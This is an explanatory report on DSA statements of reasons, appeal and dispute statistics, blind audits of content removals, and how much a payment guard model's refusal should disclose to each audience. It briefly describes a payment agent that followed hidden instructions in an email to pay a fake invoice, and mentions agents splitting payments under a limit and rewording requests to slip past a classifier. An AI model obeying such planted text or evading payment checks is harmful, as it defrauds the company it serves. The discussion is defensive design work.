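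### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to send a "statement of reasons" to anyone whose content or account they restrict. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, list the main contents: what the service did, the supporting facts, the legal or contractual grounds, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Because the grounds are those the service relied on, a service that removes a post under one rule can probably comply without checking whether the post breaks others.

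Social networks, online marketplaces and app stores must also send each statement to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs and anyone can search. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026).

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database doesn't contain the moderated content, so a reader can see that a platform removed a post as hate speech but can't see the post itself. An outsider can therefore check whether a statement is complete and consistent, but usually not whether it's correct. The Commission also removes statements from the search page after 180 days and from the download page after 18 months, so auditors who want to follow a platform for longer have to save copies.

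### What a statement can record

Suppose a platform removes an advert for fake designer watches. The advert infringes a trademark, it's a scam because buyers never receive anything, and it uses a stranger's photo without permission. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields that the platform would fill in:

| Field | Required? | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Yes | Illegal, or against the platform's terms |
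| Also illegal | No | Yes or no, for content that breaks the terms |
| Explanation of the ground | Yes | Up to 2,000 characters |
| Facts | Yes | Up to 5,000 characters |
| Main category | Yes | One value from a list of 16 |
| Additional categories | No | Further values from the same list |
| Keywords | No | One or more specific terms, such as "phishing" |

The format allows all three reasons. The platform could choose "Scams and/or fraud" as the main category and add the categories for intellectual property and privacy. But it only has to choose one category, and it could truthfully choose "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which covers almost anything.

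### Whether platforms use the optional fields

At first, platforms almost never added a second category. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023. Only Pinterest and X used additional categories, in fewer than 25,000 statements, or less than 0.04% of their own total. Four of the eight platforms used keywords. YouTube attached one to about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it hadn't finished matching its rules to the list of keywords.

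The Commission revised the fields on 1 July 2025 but left additional categories and keywords optional. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the following six months. Only Snapchat used the "also illegal" field systematically, marking 28.9% of cases, up from 12.2% in the first 100 days. LinkedIn and Pinterest state that when content breaks both the law and their policies, they report it only as a breach of their terms. Anyone who searches the database for illegal content will miss those removals, just as the reviewer of the payment log missed the attempt to overspend.

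Platforms could still explain several reasons in the free-text fields, which they have to fill in. Brandes read 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that in 18, none of the free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Most of the 18 just restated the ground or category or described the process. One of the 25 had the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. Another listed five possible reasons. Its keyword was for content not in German, but it recorded the content's language as German, so at least one of those entries must be wrong.

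A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked its work. Nearly all of the statements came from a single day, so they are more useful as examples than as a basis for estimates. They show that making a field mandatory doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

Automatic checks can find empty fields, but Brandes invented two faulty records that passed every check. One falsely reported a split decision as unanimous, and the other applied a rule to evidence that didn't satisfy it. A careful reader could find the misapplied rule by comparing it with the evidence, but could discover the misreported vote only from a separate log.

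### Comparing the database with platforms' own reports

Large platforms also publish summary reports of their moderation, which should describe the same actions as the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms:

| Platform | Database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|
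| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's statements cover less than 1% of the actions in its report. A researcher who used them to work out which rules YouTube enforces most could get the wrong answer even if every statement gave the correct reason. The differences between the statements and the report may come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law, and the data can't show which.

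Timing can also create a gap. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared the account terminations in Instagram's first four reports with the database:

| Report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 million | 0.1 million | 99% fewer |
| 2 | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% fewer |
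| 3 | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% fewer |
| 4 | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% more |

The first row is of little use for comparison because its report covers April to September 2023, and Instagram began filing statements only on 26 September. Over the other three periods together, the database has 12.5% fewer terminations than the reports. This gap is much smaller than those in the second and third rows, so Instagram may have filed some statements late. Late filing would still leave a gap of 6.5 million terminations unexplained.

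The reasons are also hard to compare. Instagram's reports use its own policy names, which don't correspond to the database's categories, and Instagram merged or renamed several of them between reports. Anyone checking whether hate speech removals match in both places would first have to decide which categories count as hate speech.

### Poor categories or unwilling platforms

Many statements give no reason except that the content broke the platform's terms. Platforms may be avoiding effort and legal risk, or the Commission's categories may not fit their rules.

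Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, tested the categories against 447 policy documents from 31 large services. They split the documents into passages and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, assign each passage to any categories that fit. They used 17 categories, one more than the Commission's list of accepted values. The model made 6,225 assignments, and 1,330 (21.4%) were to the catch-all, more than to any other category. It often assigned the catch-all alongside a specific category, including 352 times with scams.

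A model has no legal risk to avoid, so this result suggests that the categories are part of the problem. But the model wasn't very accurate. One of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing its answers, and only about 30% of the model's assignments matched hers, falling to 12% for the catch-all category.

The list of categories is better evidence than the model's choices. Every breach of a specific rule also breaches the platform's terms, so a platform can often truthfully choose either the specific category or the catch-all for breaches of its terms, and it has no instruction on which to choose. The catch-all also has its own keywords for nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which overlap with the categories for protecting minors and for prohibited products. Other rules fit no specific category, such as a marketplace's rule that sellers must pass an identity check.

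The 2025 revision may have made this worse. The old list had a category for pornography and sexualized content, which was the most common one for Pinterest and X in the first 100 days. The new list drops that category and makes "adult sexual material" a keyword under the catch-all. After the revision, Snapchat filed 93% of its statements under the catch-all, according to Trujillo and colleagues. Sexual content had been one of Snapchat's most common categories in 2023, so the new list may explain part of that share.

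A missing category can leave most removals without a policy. In Instagram's own first report, the listed policies account for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million content removals, which leaves 94% without one. The second report added a "spam" category, which made up 80% of that period's removals, and the share without a policy fell to 4%. Total removals also halved, so Instagram did more than relabel the same posts. The Commission's list has no category or keyword for spam, so a platform that mostly removes spam has good reason to use the catch-all.

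Poor categories are only part of the problem. Platforms can still explain a decision in their own words, but in most of the statements that Brandes read, they didn't. Poor categories also don't explain why Snapchat marks when content is both illegal and against its terms, while LinkedIn and Pinterest, which have the same field available, report only the breach of terms. Pinterest files almost all its statements under the content type "other" with the label "Pin", although the list of content types includes images and videos.

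"Unwilling" may be too harsh. Platforms had their own systems before the DSA, and matching thousands of internal rules to a new list takes work. Platforms also have a legal reason to be vague, since calling content illegal is a legal judgment and laws differ between countries. When *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined the fields in January 2024, only 8 of 33 were always mandatory, which left platforms a lot of discretion.

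The categories probably explain much of the catch-all's frequent use as a main category, and platforms' choices explain most of why the other fields add so little. If so, better categories alone would still leave many statements with one reason, and requiring more fields without fixing the categories would produce more catch-all entries. Trained people with no stake in the result could test this by labeling a sample of real removals using the Commission's list. If they also chose the catch-all most of the time, the list would be the main problem. The Commission discussed the database with large platforms at a workshop on 2 December 2026, so the fields may change again.

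Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements are based on platforms' terms and not on law. This is the share for the *ground*, but they also describe it as the share for the catch-all *category*. That can't be right for the early data, since most of Pinterest's 60 million statements had keywords for sexual material.

### Four outcomes of an appeal

An appeal reviewer can judge whether the stated reason was correct because they see the content, which the database leaves out. But appeal statistics usually show only whether the reviewer reversed the decision, so they don't reveal cases where the decision was right but the stated reason was wrong.

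In an invented example, a platform reviews 1,000 appeals against removals. It reverses 300 removals and upholds 700, but in 140 of the upheld cases the reviewer finds that the post broke a different rule from the one the platform cited.

| | The stated rule applies | The stated rule doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal was right** | 560 appeals. Example: the platform removes the watch advert as a scam | 140 appeals. Example: the platform removes the watch advert as nudity |
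| **Removal was wrong** | 60 appeals. Example: the platform removes a news video as graphic violence, but its rules require only a warning screen | 240 appeals. Example: the platform removes a cake recipe as a drug sale |

The platform publishes a reversal rate of 30%. One in five of the 700 upheld removals had the wrong stated reason, though a reader would probably assume that the platform handled them all correctly. In total, 380 of the 1,000 removals had the wrong reason. The reversal rate would be the same whether none of the upheld removals had the wrong reason or all 700 did.

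If the seller of the fake watches learns only that the advert contained nudity, the seller can't contest the finding of fraud. The platform would also count 140 scams or other violations as nudity, and could train a classifier on those labels.

If the stated rule applies but the content also breaks another rule, the stated reason was incomplete rather than wrong. To distinguish incomplete reasons from wrong ones, each appeal record only needs to record whether the stated rule applies and which other rules the content breaks.

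An upheld appeal also doesn't prove that the new rule caused the original removal, because the reviewer may have looked for any rule that would justify it. To find the cause, an auditor would need the moderator's notes or the classifier's output from the time of the removal.

### What published appeal rates show

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026, users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeal systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. This rate matches the one in the invented example by coincidence. Like that rate, it doesn't show how many of the remaining decisions, about 115 million here, the platforms upheld under a different rule.

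A user who loses an appeal or wants an outside opinion can go to an independent dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies. All are currently free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, decided more than 10,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, as RTÉ reported. It saw the content in nearly 3,000 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the rest it made a "default decision", which its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes as a procedural decision in the user's favor when the platform doesn't provide the content.

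The 59% isn't an error rate for removals. Euronews (2026) reported that 1,400 of the reviewed cases were about posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those. Some arithmetic gives approximate rates for the other cases:

| Type of decision | Disputes | In favor of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Content reviewed, reported hate speech left up | 1,400 | 70% |
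| Content reviewed, all other disputes | About 1,600 | About 49% |
| Default, no content reviewed | Over 7,000 | 100% |
| All decisions | Over 10,000 | About 88% |

Platforms lost 49%, 59%, 70% or 88% of the time, depending on which cases are counted. The 49% figure is the closest to an error rate for restrictions, but it may still include some cases where platforms left posts up.

The newest figures, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), are higher. The Centre received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions whose content it could review. That rate doesn't apply to all 43,000 disputes, because the total includes those it couldn't review. This period overlaps with the earlier one by six months. The rise could mean that platforms made more mistakes or that people brought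 different kinds of disputes.

The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that at another body, User Rights, the platform's decision was unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. To compare that with the Centre's 59%, a reader would need to know whether the 84.4% includes cases that User Rights decided without seeing the content.

These rates all measure who won, so they don't show how often the reviewer agreed with a restriction but not with the reason for it. That number belongs in the top right cell of the four-outcome table, and dispute bodies are well placed to collect it because their reviewers have already compared the content with the rules.

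### Why appeals are a poor sample

Even complete appeal records wouldn't show how often platforms give wrong reasons, because few people appeal and those who do aren't typical. The 165 million contested decisions equal only 11% of the 1.49 billion statements that large platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, though most of those statements came from Google Shopping.

A wrong reason can make an appeal more or less likely. Some people will appeal because the mistake is obvious. Others will give up because the notice makes no sense or because they know the post broke some other rule. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 removals and gives the wrong reason for 10,000 of them. If people appeal 1% of the 90,000 removals with correct reasons, that produces 900 appeals.

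| Share of people with a wrong reason who appeal | Their appeals | Wrong reasons as a share of all appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 18% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 5% |

The true rate is 10% in every row, but an auditor who saw only the appeals couldn't tell that 18% was too high or that 5% was too low.

A wrong reason can also lead the reviewer to the wrong decision. If the platform removed the watch advert for nudity, the seller will argue that the photo shows no nudity. A busy reviewer may agree and restore the advert without noticing the scam. The statistics would then count the removal as a mistake, although it was correct and only the stated reason and the reversal were wrong.

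Platforms can also lose without anyone reviewing the content. By the end of March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions, but it had seen the content in fewer than 150 of those it decided. It decided the rest in the user's favor by default. These defaults are evidence that platforms don't provide the content, but not that the suspensions were wrong. A platform may also restore a post because that's cheaper than defending the removal, especially when it has to pay the fee either way.

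### A blind review of a random sample

A platform can avoid these biases by reviewing a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed them. Reviewers shouldn't see the stated reason, because they would then know which rule to look for and might stop when they found something that fit.

1. **Draw the sample from all removals.** Take some from each stated rule so that rare ones are included, then weight the results by each rule's share of removals. Take at most one removal per account, since one spammer can have thousands.
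2. **Save the content and its context.** Reviewers need the post as it was, the conversation around it and the rules in force on that day.
3. **Mix in posts that the platform left up.** If every post in the set was a removal, reviewers will expect a violation and tend to find one.
4. **Have two people review each post independently.** They mark every rule as broken, not broken or unclear, and choose the action that the rules require. A third person settles disagreements, also without seeing the stated reason.
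5. **Reveal the stated reason.** Sort each removal into one of the four outcomes, and mark correct reasons that were incomplete.
6. **Compare the results with appeals from the same period.** The difference shows how far appeal statistics misrepresent ordinary removals.

In a simple random sample of 1,000 removals, a result of 14% in the top right cell would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. Weighting would change the margin somewhat.

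Reviewers make mistakes too, and this can matter more than sampling error. If blind reviewers name a different rule in 5% of cases where the stated rule was correct, the audit will find misattributed removals even on a perfect platform. The platform can measure this by including cases that a panel of experts has already settled. If reviewers notice a share *s* of the wrong reasons and wrongly reject a share *f* of the correct ones, then:

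true rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

With an observed rate of 14%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, the true rate is about 10.6%. The formula works only if the settled cases are about as hard as the rest, but experts tend to settle the easy ones first.

It helps to have a second group of reviewers, who can see the stated reason, check some of the same removals. If they reject the reason in 6% of cases and the blind reviewers reject it in 14%, seeing the reason would be causing reviewers to miss more than half of the apparent errors. Ordinary appeal reviewers normally see the reason too, so they would probably miss many of these errors.

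Outsiders can't run this audit with the public database because it doesn't include the posts. The Commission points researchers to the DSA's separate procedure for requesting platform data. Otherwise the platform has to run the audit itself or give an independent auditor access.

A blind review also can't show whether the stated reason was the actual one. If a moderator removed the watch advert because of the stranger's photo and then selected "scam" from a menu, reviewers would count the removal as correct in every respect.

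### What carries over to AI refusals

The four outcomes apply to any refusal system. To check the guard model that blocks payments, the company could give reviewers the payment and the policy, hide the guard's explanation, and mix in some payments that went through. The reasons for sampling at random also apply. If the company reviewed only the refusals that an employee complained about, it would mostly see urgent payments to genuine suppliers and few fake invoices.

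A 30% reversal rate for appeals over social media posts doesn't indicate how often a payment guard or a chat model is wrong, because the rules, the content and the people who complain differ. Article 17 applies when a hosting service restricts a user's content, so it doesn't obviously cover a chat model that declines to answer a question.

Many AI refusals can't be appealed. People rephrase the question and agents retry, but a successful second attempt isn't the same as a reversal on appeal, because the new wording may have removed the problem or may have got a harmful request past the classifier. A reviewer would have to read both versions to know which happened.

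AI refusals can also be harder to judge than removed posts, which moderators can read. If a model refuses a question about chemistry, reviewers have to guess how dangerous the answer would have been. They may also have no complete list of rules to mark, because the model learned to refuse partly from examples. The company would have to write that list first, and the audit would then measure whether refusals match the list rather than what the model learned.

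An AI developer, however, can repeat a model's decision under controlled conditions, which is nearly impossible with human moderators. A moderator who saw the watch advert six months ago can't judge it again as if for the first time. If blind reviewers find that a model's refusal cites the wrong rule, the developer can use the removal tests described earlier to find out whether that rule influenced the model.

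## Deciding which reasons to tell the person or agent refused

The payment software can record every failed check and still send the agent only "payment declined". The record can be complete because few people read it. A message to an agent or a customer may reach anyone, so the company has to decide separately what to include, based on what the recipient has to do next.

### What each audience has to decide

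The *user* here is the employee who asked the agent to pay the invoice. That employee has to decide whether to fix the payment, contest the refusal or drop the matter. To fix every problem at once, the employee needs a full list of them and the name of someone who can solve each one. To contest the refusal, the employee needs enough detail to spot a mistake. If the software matched an invoice from supplier 71 to supplier 77, the employee could notice the error from "supplier 77 is not approved" but not from "recipient not approved".

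The *acting agent* has to decide whether to fix the payment, ask a person or stop. A list of failed checks helps only if the agent knows which problems it may fix. It can add a missing invoice number, but it shouldn't look for a way around the spending limit. The message should give a next step for each problem and make clear whether the agent may retry.

The agent is also the reader the company can trust least. The agent that tried to pay the fake invoice was following hidden text in an email, and whatever it learned from the refusal could have reached the fraudster. It could also have asked an employee to approve the supplier. The payment software should therefore notify the employee directly instead of relying on the agent to summarize the refusal.

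The *operator*, the team that runs the payment software, decides whether to change a rule, approve a supplier or restrict an agent. It needs the full set of reasons because other checks may still block a payment after one is removed. It also needs the thresholds and the policy version.

To decide whether the refusals and their explanations can be trusted, an auditor needs the full record and the exact text that everyone else received. Without that text, the auditor can't catch software that records a missing sign-off as the reason but shows the employee a message blaming the supplier.

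### The case for giving every reason

The most practical argument for reporting every reason is that people can correct everything at once. In the earlier example, reporting one reason at a time caused 600 more refusals a month than giving the full list. If each extra refusal takes an employee 20 minutes, that is 200 hours a month, or $8,000 at $40 an hour.

A full list also helps people decide whether to appeal and what to contest. An employee who is told only about the problem with the supplier might spend a week proving that the supplier is genuine, then find the payment still blocked for another reason. With all the reasons, the employee could contest the one that is wrong and fix the others, or see that an appeal isn't worth the effort. The same applies to users who receive a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act.

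Giving reasons one at a time can also make a refusal look like a pretext. Suppose the company tells a supplier that it needs approval, then that the invoice is too large, then that a manager has to sign. Each reason is true, but the supplier may well suspect that the company never meant to pay. Giving all three reasons at the start avoids this, unless the company pads the list with trivial faults, which also looks like an excuse.

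Some lawmakers are moving towards more disclosure. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

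A customer given 200 data points can find errors that a short list of reasons might never reveal, such as a wrong address or someone else's debt. But the customer can't tell from the data alone which points mattered.

### The case for giving fewer

A long list of reasons can obscure the main problem. If an agent picks the wrong supplier record, the tax number, address, currency and bank country may all fail to match. Telling the agent "You may have picked the wrong supplier" is then more useful than listing the four mismatches.

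In its guidance, the US Patent and Trademark Office similarly warns people who appeal its decisions that a "shotgun" approach may weaken each issue they raise, and that winning one or two issues is almost always enough. This advice is about persuading a judge and is based on experience rather than an experiment, so it only modestly supports short refusal messages.

Details can also expose information the company has good reason to keep private, such as its list of approved suppliers or the fact that someone is on a fraud list.

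Precise reasons can also help people evade rules, especially if they reveal exact thresholds or the signals that made a classifier suspicious. A full list of reasons saves dishonest people retries too, and each retry is another chance for the company to notice them. But keeping a threshold secret is weak protection if the company allows unlimited attempts, because people can work it out from which requests are approved and which are refused. It's better to have rules that work even when everyone knows them. For example, an agent that knows the daily cap on total payments to each supplier still can't exceed it. Fraud signals, however, stop working once people know them, so they are the details most worth withholding.

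If full disclosure saves the company $8,000 a month and a typical fraud costs $4,800, disclosure is worthwhile unless it lets through two or more extra frauds a month. The company can estimate the saving fairly easily from the logs, but the number of extra frauds is mostly a guess. It could also disclose the missing sign-off, which doesn't help a fraudster who can't get one, and withhold the fraud signals.

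Finally, some laws forbid explaining a refusal. US banks, for example, may not tell a customer that they have reported a transaction as suspicious. In such cases the message should be vague, but it must still be true. "We can't process this payment" is acceptable, but "the supplier isn't approved" is not if the supplier has been approved.

A company that shortens the list for any of the other reasons should say that the list is incomplete. The message "The supplier isn't approved, and there is at least one other problem" reveals little, and it would have stopped the bookkeeper from assuming that approving the supplier was enough.

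### How AWS limits what it discloses

According to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, an access denied message includes the identifier of the policy that blocked the request only if the request comes from the same account or organization as the policy.

Even for insiders, the message includes only the policy's identifier, not its contents or the conditions that someone would have to change to grant access. In one example, an organization-wide policy stops a developer from listing information about database backups. If the developer has permission to read the policy, they can open it and look for the statement that forbids the action. Otherwise, they have to send the message to an administrator, who can then go straight to the right policy.

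The payment company could copy this by putting "recipient rule 12" in messages to its own staff and agents and letting only the payment team read the rule. But AWS's test depends on where a request comes from, and the agent with the fake invoice was inside the company, so it would have received the identifier too.

AWS also tells customers to retry after fixing a policy, and to repeat the process if another denial appears.

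### How many reasons a lender must give

US lenders and patent examiners follow different rules on how many reasons a refusal should contain. Lenders must give the principal reasons for denying credit, while examiners should ordinarily give every valid reason for rejecting a claim.

The credit requirement comes from Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires specific reasons. A lender can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell applicants that they didn't reach a qualifying score. "Payment breaks company policy" would not meet that standard.

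CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, doesn't set the number of reasons a lender must give, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered and include every principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

Choosing the principal reasons is harder than it sounds when a lender adds up points for many factors. The commentary accepts several methods. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 165 and the applicant has 120 points:

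| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 80 | 40 |
| Existing debts | 50 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Age of automobile | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 |

The first method ranks length of residence first, and the second ranks payment history first. Both methods comply, so a count of top reasons alone would reflect the lender's choice of method as well as its applicants' problems. The principal reason also isn't the only one, since raising any single factor to the average of applicants who barely passed would still leave this applicant at least 25 points short.

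The commentary allows something close to stop-at-first evaluation. Some lenders score an application and then have a person review it. If the score alone leads to a denial, the reasons must come from the score, and the lender doesn't have to find out what a reviewer would have objected to. If the application passes the scoring but the reviewer denies it, the reasons must come from the review. If the score is borderline and the reviewer then denies the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

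The credit standard therefore mainly requires *faithful* reasons. Citing a rule that didn't cause the guard model's refusal would fail the standard, even if the payment broke that rule. A company that hasn't tested its guard model should write "this payment breaks the recipient rule", which it can check, instead of "we refused this payment because of the recipient rule".

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars about denial notices, one on decisions that use complex algorithms and one on the proper use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed guidance on applying this requirement to such algorithms but left the requirement itself in place.

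The CFPB also finalized two amendments to Regulation B in 2026. One, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July and covers unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs. The other covers small-business lending, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Neither amendment's stated subjects include denial notices.

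### Why patent examiners give every ground

A patent application contains claims, which define what the inventor wants to protect. An examiner can reject a claim because someone else described the invention earlier, because its wording is unclear, or on several other grounds. USPTO's *707.07(g) Piecemeal Examination* tells examiners that they should ordinarily reject each claim on all valid grounds, even when an earlier invention already seems sufficient reason. The aim is to let the applicant "reply completely at the earliest opportunity", according to Wiki Law School's *MPEP 706*, which reproduces text from the same manual.

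Under the guidance, examiners should also avoid citing too many earlier inventions and, in some circumstances, should leave out minor technical rejections. BlueIron's *MPEP § 707.07*, an annotated copy of part of the manual, includes the federal rule that an examiner's action must be complete, with exceptions for cases such as an application that improperly combines separate inventions. Examining every claim in detail would make little sense if the applicant must first split the application.

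| | Credit denial | Patent rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Which reasons | The principal ones, from factors the lender actually considered | Ordinarily every valid ground, even if one seems sufficient |
| How many | No fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help | No fixed number, but without needless references |
| How much detail | Naming the factor is enough | A full explanation for grounds other than earlier inventions |
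| What the applicant can do next | Correct an error, reapply or try another lender | Amend the claim or argue with the examiner |

The two standards suit different kinds of refusal. Most applicants for credit lose points on most scoring factors, and often no single factor decides the result, so a list of everything that counted against them would be long and not very informative. Each ground for rejecting a patent claim is enough by itself, so an applicant who fixes one can still be rejected on the others.

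The $4,800 payment is more like the patent claim because each failed check would stop it on its own. The company should therefore tell the employee about all three, which is within the CFPB's suggested maximum. If the company used a risk score that added up dozens of weak signals, the lender's approach would be a better model.

The patent guidance on piecemeal examination seems to have stayed the same. The available text in USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2014) carries a 2015 revision mark, and the latest revision of the whole manual is from November 2024. A USPTO contents list from March 2026 still includes the section.

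Recent changes affect when a ground for refusal counts as valid. In August 2025, a USPTO memo reminded examiners in software fields how to handle close calls about whether patents can cover a given kind of invention. Sterne Kessler's *The USPTO Publishes Reminders to Examiners on Evaluating Subject Matter Eligibility* reports that examiners should reject a claim as ineligible only if it is more likely than not to be ineligible. The office has also announced an update to its examination manual on the same subject, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance and Updates the MPEP Following Ex Parte Desjardins*.

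A threshold like this is useful for any system that gives several uncertain reasons. If a classifier is 60% sure of each of three reasons and its errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 22%. The operator might want to see all three with their probabilities, but a user who receives a list will probably assume that it's all correct. The company could set the threshold above 50% for the reasons it sends to users.

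### What experiments show about explanations

There is some experimental evidence that explanations make refusals more acceptable, but it compares giving a reason with giving none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with AI responses prepared in advance, some correct and some false. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. Some refusals said only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others added that the AI had found too little or conflicting information.

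Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5:

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains was significant. The gain may have shrunk because people who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock explanations twice, which might have made the explanations seem automatic. If so, a specific reason might remain more helpful when refusals are frequent, but the experiment didn't test that.

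Satisfaction is also a poor guide to what a refusal should contain. In every group that saw refusals, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones. A company that chose its messages by satisfaction alone could choose a pleasant message over a useful one.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of declining a request. People's ratings were more closely tied to whether the response matched their expectations than to why they had made the request. They rated every way of declining below full compliance, but disliked partial compliance least. For payments, partial compliance could mean saving the refused payment as a draft, so the employee only has to fix the problems and resubmit it.

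Neither experiment varied the number of reasons or measured whether people understood a refusal, corrected a mistake or made a better appeal. The refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also came from a lack of knowledge, so participants had no rule violation to correct or contest. These results therefore neither support nor contradict the CFPB's figure of four, which is an official judgment.

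The company could collect better evidence by testing messages on its own employees. When a refused payment has at least three problems, it would randomly send the employee one of three messages: the main reason alone, the main reason with a note that others exist, or the full list. It could then ask employees what they need to fix, and record whether the next attempt succeeds and whether any appeal addresses a check that gave the wrong result.

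### A disclosure table for the $4,800 payment

The table shows what the company could tell each audience, based on the fuller record of this payment, which includes the duplicate-invoice check. The agent's version leaves out the $1,000 limit because the company has no daily cap yet, so an agent that knew the limit could split the payment into smaller ones.

| Information | Agent | Employee who requested the payment | Payment team | Auditor |
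|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 77 isn't approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The amount is over the limit | Yes, without the figure | Yes, with the figure | Yes, with the figure | Yes, with the figure |
| Nobody has signed off | Yes | Yes, with the name of a manager who can | Yes | Yes |
| The duplicate-invoice check couldn't run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next step | Find the invoice number, then wait for the employee | Confirm that the supplier and the invoice are genuine | Decide on the supplier and the limit separately | Compare the messages with the record |
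| Full list of approved suppliers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signals of possible fraud | No | No | Only staff who investigate fraud | Yes, if the law allows it |
| Messages sent to the others | No | The agent's | All | All |
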